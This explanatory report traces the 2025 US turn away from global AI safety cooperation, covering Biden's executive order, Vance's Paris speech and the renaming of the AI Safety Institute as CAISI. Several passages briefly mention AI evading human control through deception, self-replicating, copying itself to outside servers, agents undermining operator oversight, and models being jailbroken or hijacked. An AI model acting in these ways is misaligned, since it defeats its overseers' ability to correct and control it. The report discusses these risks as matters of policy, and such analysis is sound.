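# The United States government's rejection of the global AI safety framing in 2025

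## What was the global AI safety framing, and what was the US role in it?

In 2023 and 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States tried to persuade other governments that advanced artificial intelligence endangers people in every country and that states should manage the danger together. In 2025, under President Donald Trump, it turned against that idea. Vice President JD Vance spoke against it at a summit in Paris in February. In June the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Later that year, American diplomats at the United Nations rejected global governance of AI, by which they mostly meant centralized control by international bodies.

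### The terms

The global AI safety framing is the view that advanced AI poses dangers to people in every country and that governments should manage them together. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the United Nations should bring all sides together to reduce long-term global risks, and that AI was such a risk (the Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting* has a machine-made transcript).

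A humanity-wide risk appeal is a public warning or demand about AI addressed to all governments on behalf of humanity. In a March 2023 open letter, for example, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders asked for a pause in training the most advanced systems.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. For example, someone could use an AI model to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Loss of control means that nobody can correct or stop an AI system, such as when a model copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. Many people who worry about extinction worry that loss of control could lead to it, but a loss of control could also be local and survivable.

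The race framing treats AI as a contest between nations, in which the main danger is that a rival wins. An official who thinks this way worries less about a fault in an American model than about a Chinese model that outperforms it. A government can hold this view alongside the global safety framing, as the Biden administration did.

### 2023: a warning, an order and a declaration

The best-known appeal came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. On 30 May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the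 leading AI companies. Professors at Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, compared the effort he wanted with the cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war.

None of this was US policy. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Google owns DeepMind, so Washington had more power over the signers' firms than any other government. It first used that power to seek voluntary safety commitments from leading American companies, which Biden and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in July, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The extinction warning had meanwhile reached the UN. According to the Diplo Foundation transcript of his July speech, Guterres told the Council that the makers of AI had themselves warned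 of existential risks, probably referring to the May statement.

Biden moved from promises to requirements on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. (An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it.) *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, is 36 pages long and mostly covers ordinary harms. Biden opens by listing fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. A narrower, more technical part of the order belongs to the global AI safety framing.

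Biden's AI safety policy centered on the "dual-use foundation model", which it defined as a large, broadly capable model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For example, such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, or evade "human control or oversight" through deception. American policy therefore recognized loss of control as one of several risks from AI.

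Under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defense, Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of these models to report their training plans, how they protect the model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the results of their red-team tests. These tests deliberately look for dangerous behavior, in this case including help with biological weapons and possible self-replication by the model. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model that took more than 10^26 elementary calculations to train, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 calculations a second, also had to report them. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to reach the 10^26 threshold.

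In the order, Biden also promised to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", and instructed the Secretary of State to lead efforts toward a strong international framework for managing AI's risks. Of all the US documents of the period, the order comes closest to directing officials to act on the global AI safety framing.

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and of unintended problems of control. It describes many of the risks as "inherently international in nature" and therefore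 best addressed through cooperation.

The signatories made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write risk-based policies at home, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They allowed for differences in national law and asked governments to consider a "pro-innovation" approach. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration. By signing it, the United States accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe and that countries should manage the risk together. This was a cautious form of the global AI safety framing, much weaker than the May statement.

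Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo attended the summit, and the U.S. Department of Commerce used the occasion to announce the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluate the most advanced models, and work with similar institutes in allied countries, beginning with Britain's. NIST (2023) described the institute as part of its response to Biden's order. That dependence on the order became awkward after a new president withdrew it.

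### 2024: the United Nations and the safety institutes

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, without a vote. The United States had drafted it, and 123 other countries, including China, co-sponsored it (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024). Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, told the Assembly that it had a chance "to choose as one united global community to govern this technology" (Besheer, *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems*, 2024). The tone of her speech plainly endorsed the global safety framing, but the resolution is mainly about how AI can speed up sustainable development, and it is not binding.

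That summer the United States backed a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In November, American officials hosted a meeting in San Francisco that launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A month later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken described the network's work as writing shared benchmarks for testing AI systems, to give developers practical guidance.

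### What Blinken asked of the Security Council

Blinken gave that description on 19 December 2024, while chairing a Security Council meeting on AI during the US presidency of the Council. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), shows how far the administration was willing to go.

Blinken asked other Security Council members to reject and condemn malicious uses of AI by anyone, and he asked countries with leading technology sectors to do more to uphold security standards. His largest request was for the Council to use its collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He argued that it had adapted before to the great threats of its time, including the spread of nuclear weapons. The Council can impose obligations on states, so "enforce" was a strong word, though "help" and "eventually" softened it. Blinken proposed no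 treaty, inspectors or text to vote on, and his government had a month left in office.

He also went through the American record: the company commitments; a code of conduct for AI developers from the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies; the General Assembly resolution; the network of safety institutes; guidelines on military AI that nearly 60 governments had accepted; and a first international treaty on AI, which the United States had signed with the European Union and nine other countries.

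He named four dangers, all involving misuse or malfunction: cyberattacks that are more destructive and harder to trace, surveillance of journalists and dissidents, disinformation, and weapons whose algorithms malfunction and start a conflict by accident. He did not mention extinction or a general loss of human control over AI.

Others at the meeting went further than Blinken. Guterres spoke of the fate of humankind and urged governments to quickly set up the UN scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI that they had agreed to in September; Blinken mentioned neither. South Korea's delegate, Hwang, warned that threats could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people who abuse it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and one of two experts Blinken had invited to brief the Council, said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He expected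 superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, to stay under human control when it came. Speakers thus disagreed about existential risk, and the US, which hosted the meeting, did not take up the idea.

### The race side of the earlier policy

US policy under Biden combined cooperation with restrictions. Throughout his presidency, the United States used export controls, rules that stop companies from selling certain technologies abroad, to keep China from getting advanced AI technology, especially the chips that train large models. Biden's 2023 order both promised to promote safety principles with competitors and told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who trained large, potentially dangerous models on their machines.

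The US and China disagreed in their talks on AI. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, trace the talks from a meeting between Biden and President Xi Jinping in November 2023. Officials of both countries held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards the Americans complained of Chinese "misuse of AI" and the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressures", which Camp and Bachman take to mean the export controls. The one substantial result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Much of the other American diplomacy took place through the G7, which does not include China, and China declined to sign the US-led declaration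 on military AI.

The UN Security Council record of the December meeting shows that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, accused the United States of writing rules for others and exempting itself. He pointed out that the American resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, yet the US government had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies eight days before the meeting. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to "small enclaves with high walls", fairly clearly referring to the chip controls. Both men had an obvious interest in seeing such restrictions lifted, and Nebenzia wanted AI off the Council's agenda altogether. But they were right that the US government was asking for common norms while trying to keep the most important inputs from its main competitor.

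American policy already framed AI as a race before Trump returned to office. The Biden administration added the belief that the United States could compete with China and still lead a common effort on safety.

### January 2025

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, the same day. He used Executive Order 14148, which includes Biden's order as item (ggg) in a long list of cancellations, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Camp and Bachman, like many others, attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, but the text of that order in the Federal Register (2025) already describes Biden's as "revoked".

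In Executive Order 14179, Trump also told his advisers on science, AI and national security to write an action plan and to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Camp and Bachman summarize the aim as sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance".

Revoking Biden's order had a limited immediate effect. Camp and Bachman note that agencies had already finished most of the tasks it gave them. Developers' reporting duties and the instruction to build an international framework lost their legal basis. The American signature on the Bletchley declaration remained, because a domestic order cannot undo it, and the US AISI stayed open, although the order it served was gone. In April 2025, before the action plan was written, Camp and Bachman thought the new administration might move away from multilateral governance but would probably not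 end American efforts to advance international measures on AI.

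## What did Vance say in Paris, and why did the US not sign?

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice President JD Vance gave his first major foreign speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The same day, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China, India and every EU country signed. The refusal was less clearly a rejection of AI safety than the speech was, because the declaration had little to do with safety and the objections that news reports attributed to the Americans were mostly about other things.

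### How France had already changed the summit

The Paris meeting was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. Britain called the first one the AI Safety Summit. France, which chaired the third with India, called it the AI Action Summit and made it much bigger. The earlier summits focused tightly on safety and had limited participation, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. About 100 countries took part in Paris, which also had four days of scientific and cultural events beforehand and side events for nearly every interest group. RUSI compares the plan for Paris to the UN's climate conferences and calls the summit a successful fundraiser.

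France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion over the next few years around the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. On 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, President Emmanuel Macron called for simpler rules in France and the EU so that Europe could catch up with other countries, and complained that Europeans were usually "too slow" (Fortune, 2025). Closing the first day, he thanked entrepreneurs and investors alongside ministers and heads of state (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*).

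The declaration was also ready before Vance spoke. EU governments finished voting on the evening of 6 February, all in favor, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The next day the Council circulated the text leaders were due to adopt in Paris (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). American negotiators may have influenced earlier drafts, but Vance's speech cannot explain why the declaration contains so little about safety.

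A presenter on the American radio network NPR, introducing a report from Paris by Shivaram (2025), described the summit as "becoming less and less about safety". That was accurate, and the summit's hosts were responsible for most of the shift.

The makeup of the American delegation fit the new agenda. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited three unnamed people, two of them close to the planning, who said the delegation would not include technical staff from the US AISI. Another version of the story, *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff*, reported that the White House science office had confirmed it was sending Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI.

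This is fairly good evidence of who was going to Paris, but weaker evidence of why. The administration may have wanted to keep the institute away from an international stage. It may also have thought that a summit about investment would have little work for people who test models.

### The speech

Early in a speech of about fifteen minutes, Vance said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He argued that conferences on new technology tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite attitude. Restricting it now, he said, would unfairly help the companies already ahead and paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations.

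He then listed four aims. The first was to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner of other countries. Vance said the country had advanced chip design, the best algorithms and the applications built on them, and he promised that the most powerful systems would be built there with American-made chips. He added that the United States wanted to work with everyone in the room, provided that international regulatory regimes encouraged AI rather than strangling it. Vance therefore left room for international rules, but he wanted other governments to adopt rules like America's, or at least to stop regulating American companies.

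His second aim was to prevent "excessive regulation", which he said could kill the industry as it was taking off. He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, its data protection law, but did not name the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI itself. He warned that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that".

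The third aim was to keep AI free of "ideological bias" and prevent its use for censorship. Vance mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He named no company, but a report in The Times of London, reposted on Storyfa, linked the remark to a blunder by Google's image tool. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was at the summit.

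The fourth was a "pro-worker growth path". Vance promised that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings", and said that too many AI industry leaders missed the point when they talked about replacing workers.

Vance's best-remembered line came later in the speech, in a passage on electricity and factories. He complained that some of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said; countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. By saying "won," he framed AI as a race.

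Vance was also suspicious of the people who ask for safety rules. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often" those who already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the incumbent. He did not mention the 2023 extinction statement, but his question applies most obviously to the company heads who had signed it. His argument is about the motives of the people giving the warning and does not address whether the warning is true.

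Vance was more alarmed about authoritarian governments, which he said had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, collect foreign data and spread propaganda. He told the other delegations that working with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and gave cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He did not name China but clearly meant it. Fortune had reported that Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris for the summit.

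Vance ended by describing how, on his visit, he had held the saber of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. It made him think of weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He suggested that people might also consider AI dangerous, but that holding back would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. His one concession was that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", though he added that "focus matters".

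### What Vance left out

Vance said "safety" five times but never used the word to refer to a specific danger from an AI system. He did not discuss extinction or loss of control, and he said nothing about AI helping someone make a biological weapon, a danger Biden's order had singled out. He also did not mention the US AISI or the commitments American companies had made to test their models.

The closest Vance came to warning of a risk to all humanity was a promise to stop adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". By "our people" he meant the citizens of America and its partners, and the threat was that a hostile government would get the technology.

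Vance's comparison of AI to a sword explains the omission better than any other part of the speech. A sword is dangerous or useful depending on who holds it, so the sensible policy is to make sure the right side has the best one. This reasoning applies to some of the dangers that worried Biden's officials, such as surveillance or cyberattacks by a hostile state. It does not apply to accidents, or to loss of control, where an AI system that nobody can correct would be dangerous even if Americans built it.

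Unlike Yann LeCun at the Security Council two months before, Vance did not dispute the evidence for such dangers but moved on to AI's opportunities. His concession is hard to interpret because he accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate without saying which ones, or what his government would do about them.

### What the declaration contained

The declaration is a short text in six numbered paragraphs. The official version is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The signatories listed six priorities:

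- making AI accessible, to reduce the gap between countries that have it and countries that do not;
- keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation while avoiding "market concentration";
- using AI in ways that are good for jobs;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- strengthening international cooperation and coordination in governance.

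Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. Governments agreed to set up observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and welcomed another, with the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use.

The participants reaffirmed their commitment to start the Global Dialogue and the UN scientific panel, which Guterres had urged governments in December to set up quickly. They also called for a "global reflection" on subjects including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and copyright.

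The Paris statement has one paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated information. The statement contains no warning of catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley declaration, and no mention of extinction or loss of control. The headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) is therefore rather misleading.

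The declaration is not binding, and some of its language came from the United States. Its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" had appeared in the title of Biden's executive order on AI and in the General Assembly resolution that the United States drafted a year earlier.

Published counts of the signatories run from 58 to 64. On the day, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* counted 58 countries. The French president's press office issued a list with 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names only 57 countries. It also names 15 organizations, including the UN, the OECD and several non-profits. The list on the Canadian prime minister's website includes Cambodia and omits the duplicate Estonia, which makes 58 countries. The European Union and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60.

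About sixty governments signed, but sources disagree about what the figure of 61 includes. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs together, while The Times reported 61 countries alone. Climate Action, a group that promotes sustainable business, also counted 61 countries and added the EU and the African Union to reach 63. Probably a few governments signed late, and writers disagreed about whether the two blocs counted as countries.

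### Why the United States refused

The American government did not immediately explain its decision not to sign, Reuters reported. A few days later there was still no official statement, according to *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, an article in the human resources magazine HCAMag. Accounts of the American objections come from other people.

The best account is in a Financial Times report, reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. An official from a country that signed told the newspaper that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The official is anonymous and represents the other side of the argument, but was present for the negotiations. The Times report on Storyfa adds that the United States had pushed negotiators to remove the words about inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI and about international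 frameworks. Politico also named the "sustainable" and "inclusive" passages as the obstacle, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. CSIS gives both explanations, which could both be true, since a government could dislike the text for its social aims and for its support of international bodies.

*The Paris Summit*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, gives a different account, in which the Americans objected specifically to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. Either the claim is wrong, or negotiators removed a passage on existential risk from an earlier draft. If they did, the Americans got their way on that point and still refused to sign. This account would be the only direct evidence that they were rejecting the global AI safety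 framing in particular, and it is thin.

The declaration that the United States declined to sign in Paris barely mentioned the idea that advanced AI endangers everyone. It did call for governments to manage AI together, by making international governance a priority and supporting the two UN bodies, and the Americans reportedly disliked this. Refusing to sign was still a real change. The Financial Times noted that both the United States and Britain had signed similar declarations, also non-binding, at the earlier summits.

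### Why Britain refused

Britain, which had hosted the first of the three summits, also refused to sign, but its official complaint was nearly the reverse of America's. A government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. According to HCAMag, the spokesperson also said that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

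There are reasons to doubt Britain's complaint that the declaration was too thin. Somebody close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with that complaint. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest. Heise online noted reports suggesting that London saw little point in a declaration without the United States, the leading AI power. The philosopher John Tasioulas takes a similar view in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit*. He thinks Britain was aligning itself with Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's.

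These explanations can all be partly true. A government that wants both stronger language on national security and good relations with Washington could easily turn down a vague text the Americans had rejected. Britain's refusal is at most weak evidence that it had given up on global safety work, and its later policy is a better guide.

### First reactions

Supporters mostly saw the speech as an attack on European regulation. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, said Vance had "reset the global dialogue" and praised him for rejecting rules built on precaution. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. Hodges (2025) argued in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI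 Agenda*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, that Vance had put the EU, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party on notice. Hodges quoted Vance's concession on safety, but only to introduce his own point that too much caution stifles innovation.

Journalists noticed how hard the message was on allies. AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) described the United States as having room for others on the "Trump train" but "no problem leaving you behind". A TechCrunch report, reposted as Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, found the disagreement smaller than it sounded, because European officials at the summit were also talking about lighter regulation. They still defended the AI Act, arguing that people would not trust AI unless it was safe.

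None of the leading American AI laboratories is on the French list of signatories. The only AI company on it is Hugging Face, an American firm that hosts openly shared models. Not much follows from this, because most signatories are governments and few companies of any kind signed.

People who wanted the summits to deal with safety blamed the whole event, not only Vance. The European Policy Centre saw a "shift away from AI safety" under pressure from the race between the United States and China. It noted that the declaration had no substantial safety commitments, even though the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had commissioned after Bletchley, was already available. RUSI wrote of a winter for AI safety, though it thought a new spring might follow. Tasioulas called Paris a missed opportunity and suggested that the two refusals to sign mattered more than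 the declaration.

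## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's staff had reportedly not been included in the US delegation to the Paris summit four months earlier. CAISI would still be part of NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test models for some of the worst kinds of misuse. Lutnick also told it to study rivals' AI and oppose foreign regulation, and dropped the aim of making AI safe in cooperation with other countries.

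### The institute under Biden

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute in November 2023. Besides evaluating advanced models and working with allied institutes, it would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks.

Secretary Raimondo published a fuller strategy as the Seoul summit began in May 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department listed "limited national and global coordination" among the problems the institute should address. It also promised to help launch a network of institutes that would promote trustworthy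 AI "for people around the world".

This turned the global AI safety framing into a work program, although the framing was never neutral between countries. Raimondo wanted the rules for AI to be written "by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". She named Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the EU's AI Office as partners, but not China.

The institute relied on companies' consent. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research and testing, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but they were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

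### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick presented the change as a release from controls. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, which tested models that companies submitted voluntarily. Biden's policy came closest to compulsion in its requirement to report on large models, but Trump had already revoked the order behind that requirement in January.

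The department then listed six tasks for CAISI. Set against the earlier documents, they look like this:

| Function | US AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements on research and testing | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Evaluations | Tests of advanced models for potential and emerging risks | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" to national security; assessments of American and adversary AI, and of international competition |
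| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing; authentication of AI-generated content | Security of AI systems; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| International work | Coordination with allied institutes; a global scientific network | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; US "dominance" of international AI standards |

The first row hardly changed. CAISI would also be industry's main government contact for testing, which fits the institute's existing work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The remaining task, coordinating evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, is ordinary work for a testing body.

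The international part of the institute's work changed most. Lutnick's department did not mention allies, partner institutes or the network that American officials had launched seven months earlier. The only foreign parties in the six tasks are adversaries and governments that might regulate American companies. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The list also omits authentication of AI-generated content, which the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had treated as a priority.

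Biden's order had covered any powerful model that could evade human control through deception. Under its new tasks, CAISI would look for "covert, malicious behavior", including backdoors (hidden functions that someone has planted in a system), but only in adversaries' AI. The concern was now tampering by foreign developers, so an American model that misled its own developers would not fall under this task.

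### "Demonstrable risks"

The department said that CAISI's national security tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not define "demonstrable", but the most natural reading is a risk that testers can show in an existing model. For example, they can give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it writes a working attack, or measure how much it helps a novice with a dangerous chemistry problem.

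This emphasis tends to exclude existential risk and the more serious forms of loss of control, because in June 2025 the case for taking them seriously rested largely on arguments about future systems. Testers can demonstrate discrimination and disinformation, which Biden had also listed, but the department excluded them by limiting these evaluations to national security.

Focusing on demonstrable risks is reasonable. A small agency should probably spend its time on things it can measure, and a test result is more persuasive to a skeptical official than a forecast. But some dangers might become demonstrable only when it is too late to do much about them, and people who worry about losing control of AI think it is one of these dangers.

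However, a risk can be "demonstrable" before it causes harm. CAISI could test whether a model helps with biological weapons without waiting for an attack, and it could likewise test whether a model tries to copy itself or get around its operators. Biden's order had asked developers for results on self-replication. The department's choice of examples therefore excluded risks that the word "demonstrable" did not.

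The list later grew. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls or human oversight. It advises developers to watch for such behavior, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. These are practical steps for dealing with small-scale loss of control, a subject Lutnick's department had left out sixteen months earlier.

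### The case that the mission continued

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported in June 2025 that CAISI would keep working on guidance, testing and evaluation, with a lighter approach to regulation. CAISI would also stay within NIST and work with its other AI programs, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told the agency's advisory committee a week after the name change was announced, according to his slides, *NIST Announcements* (2025).

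Some of the old projects also survived. In February 2025, before it was renamed, the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesize a particular substance. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best model was right about 67% of the time.

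More worryingly, models often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. A safety institute would do this kind of work under any name, and the result would be useful to any government.

International cooperation continued, even though Lutnick's department had left it out of the six tasks. NIST has reported joint work between CAISI and its British counterpart, which had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. It also posted a list of key practices for evaluating AI from the international network of institutes, whose name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. CAISI's researchers evidently kept working with allies on the same technical questions, though without presenting the work as a shared defense against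 a common danger.

### The case that it became a competitiveness body

Three of the six tasks concern rivals or foreign regulators. The aim for standards also changed from coordination to "dominance." A country can benefit from a good shared standard for testing AI even if another country wrote it, but an official told to dominate standards has a reason to care who wrote them.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is the best evidence of how the change worked in practice. The center published it on 30 September 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds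 Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models were behind on performance, cost, security and adoption.

Some of these findings are about safety in an ordinary sense and would matter to users in any country. DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack (tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions) and to jailbreak (getting a model past its own safeguards).

Price and adoption are matters for a market analyst. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and that the models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. CAISI's report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Lutnick also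 warned that relying on them was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025).

CAISI and Lutnick presented the tests, which may well have been accurate, as a reason to buy American. The evaluation had little to do with dangers that Chinese and American developers might share. The race framing had shaped both what CAISI measured and how officials talked about the results.

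After the renaming, CAISI's technical staff continued much of their earlier work, but officials changed its purpose. The contrast between the old and new institutes is easy to exaggerate, because the original was a national body that worked with friendly countries and was never a common institution for managing AI on everyone's behalf.

### Money and directors

CAISI is very small for an agency with six large tasks. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and some of its staff have left, according to a November 2026 AP story that La Nación reprinted as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

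The renamed institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

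These facts do not strongly favor either reading, because a government that wanted to dominate international standards would also need a well-funded center with a stable director. They suggest that the administration did not consider CAISI very important, at least until models became good enough at hacking to alarm officials.

### Testing without publishing

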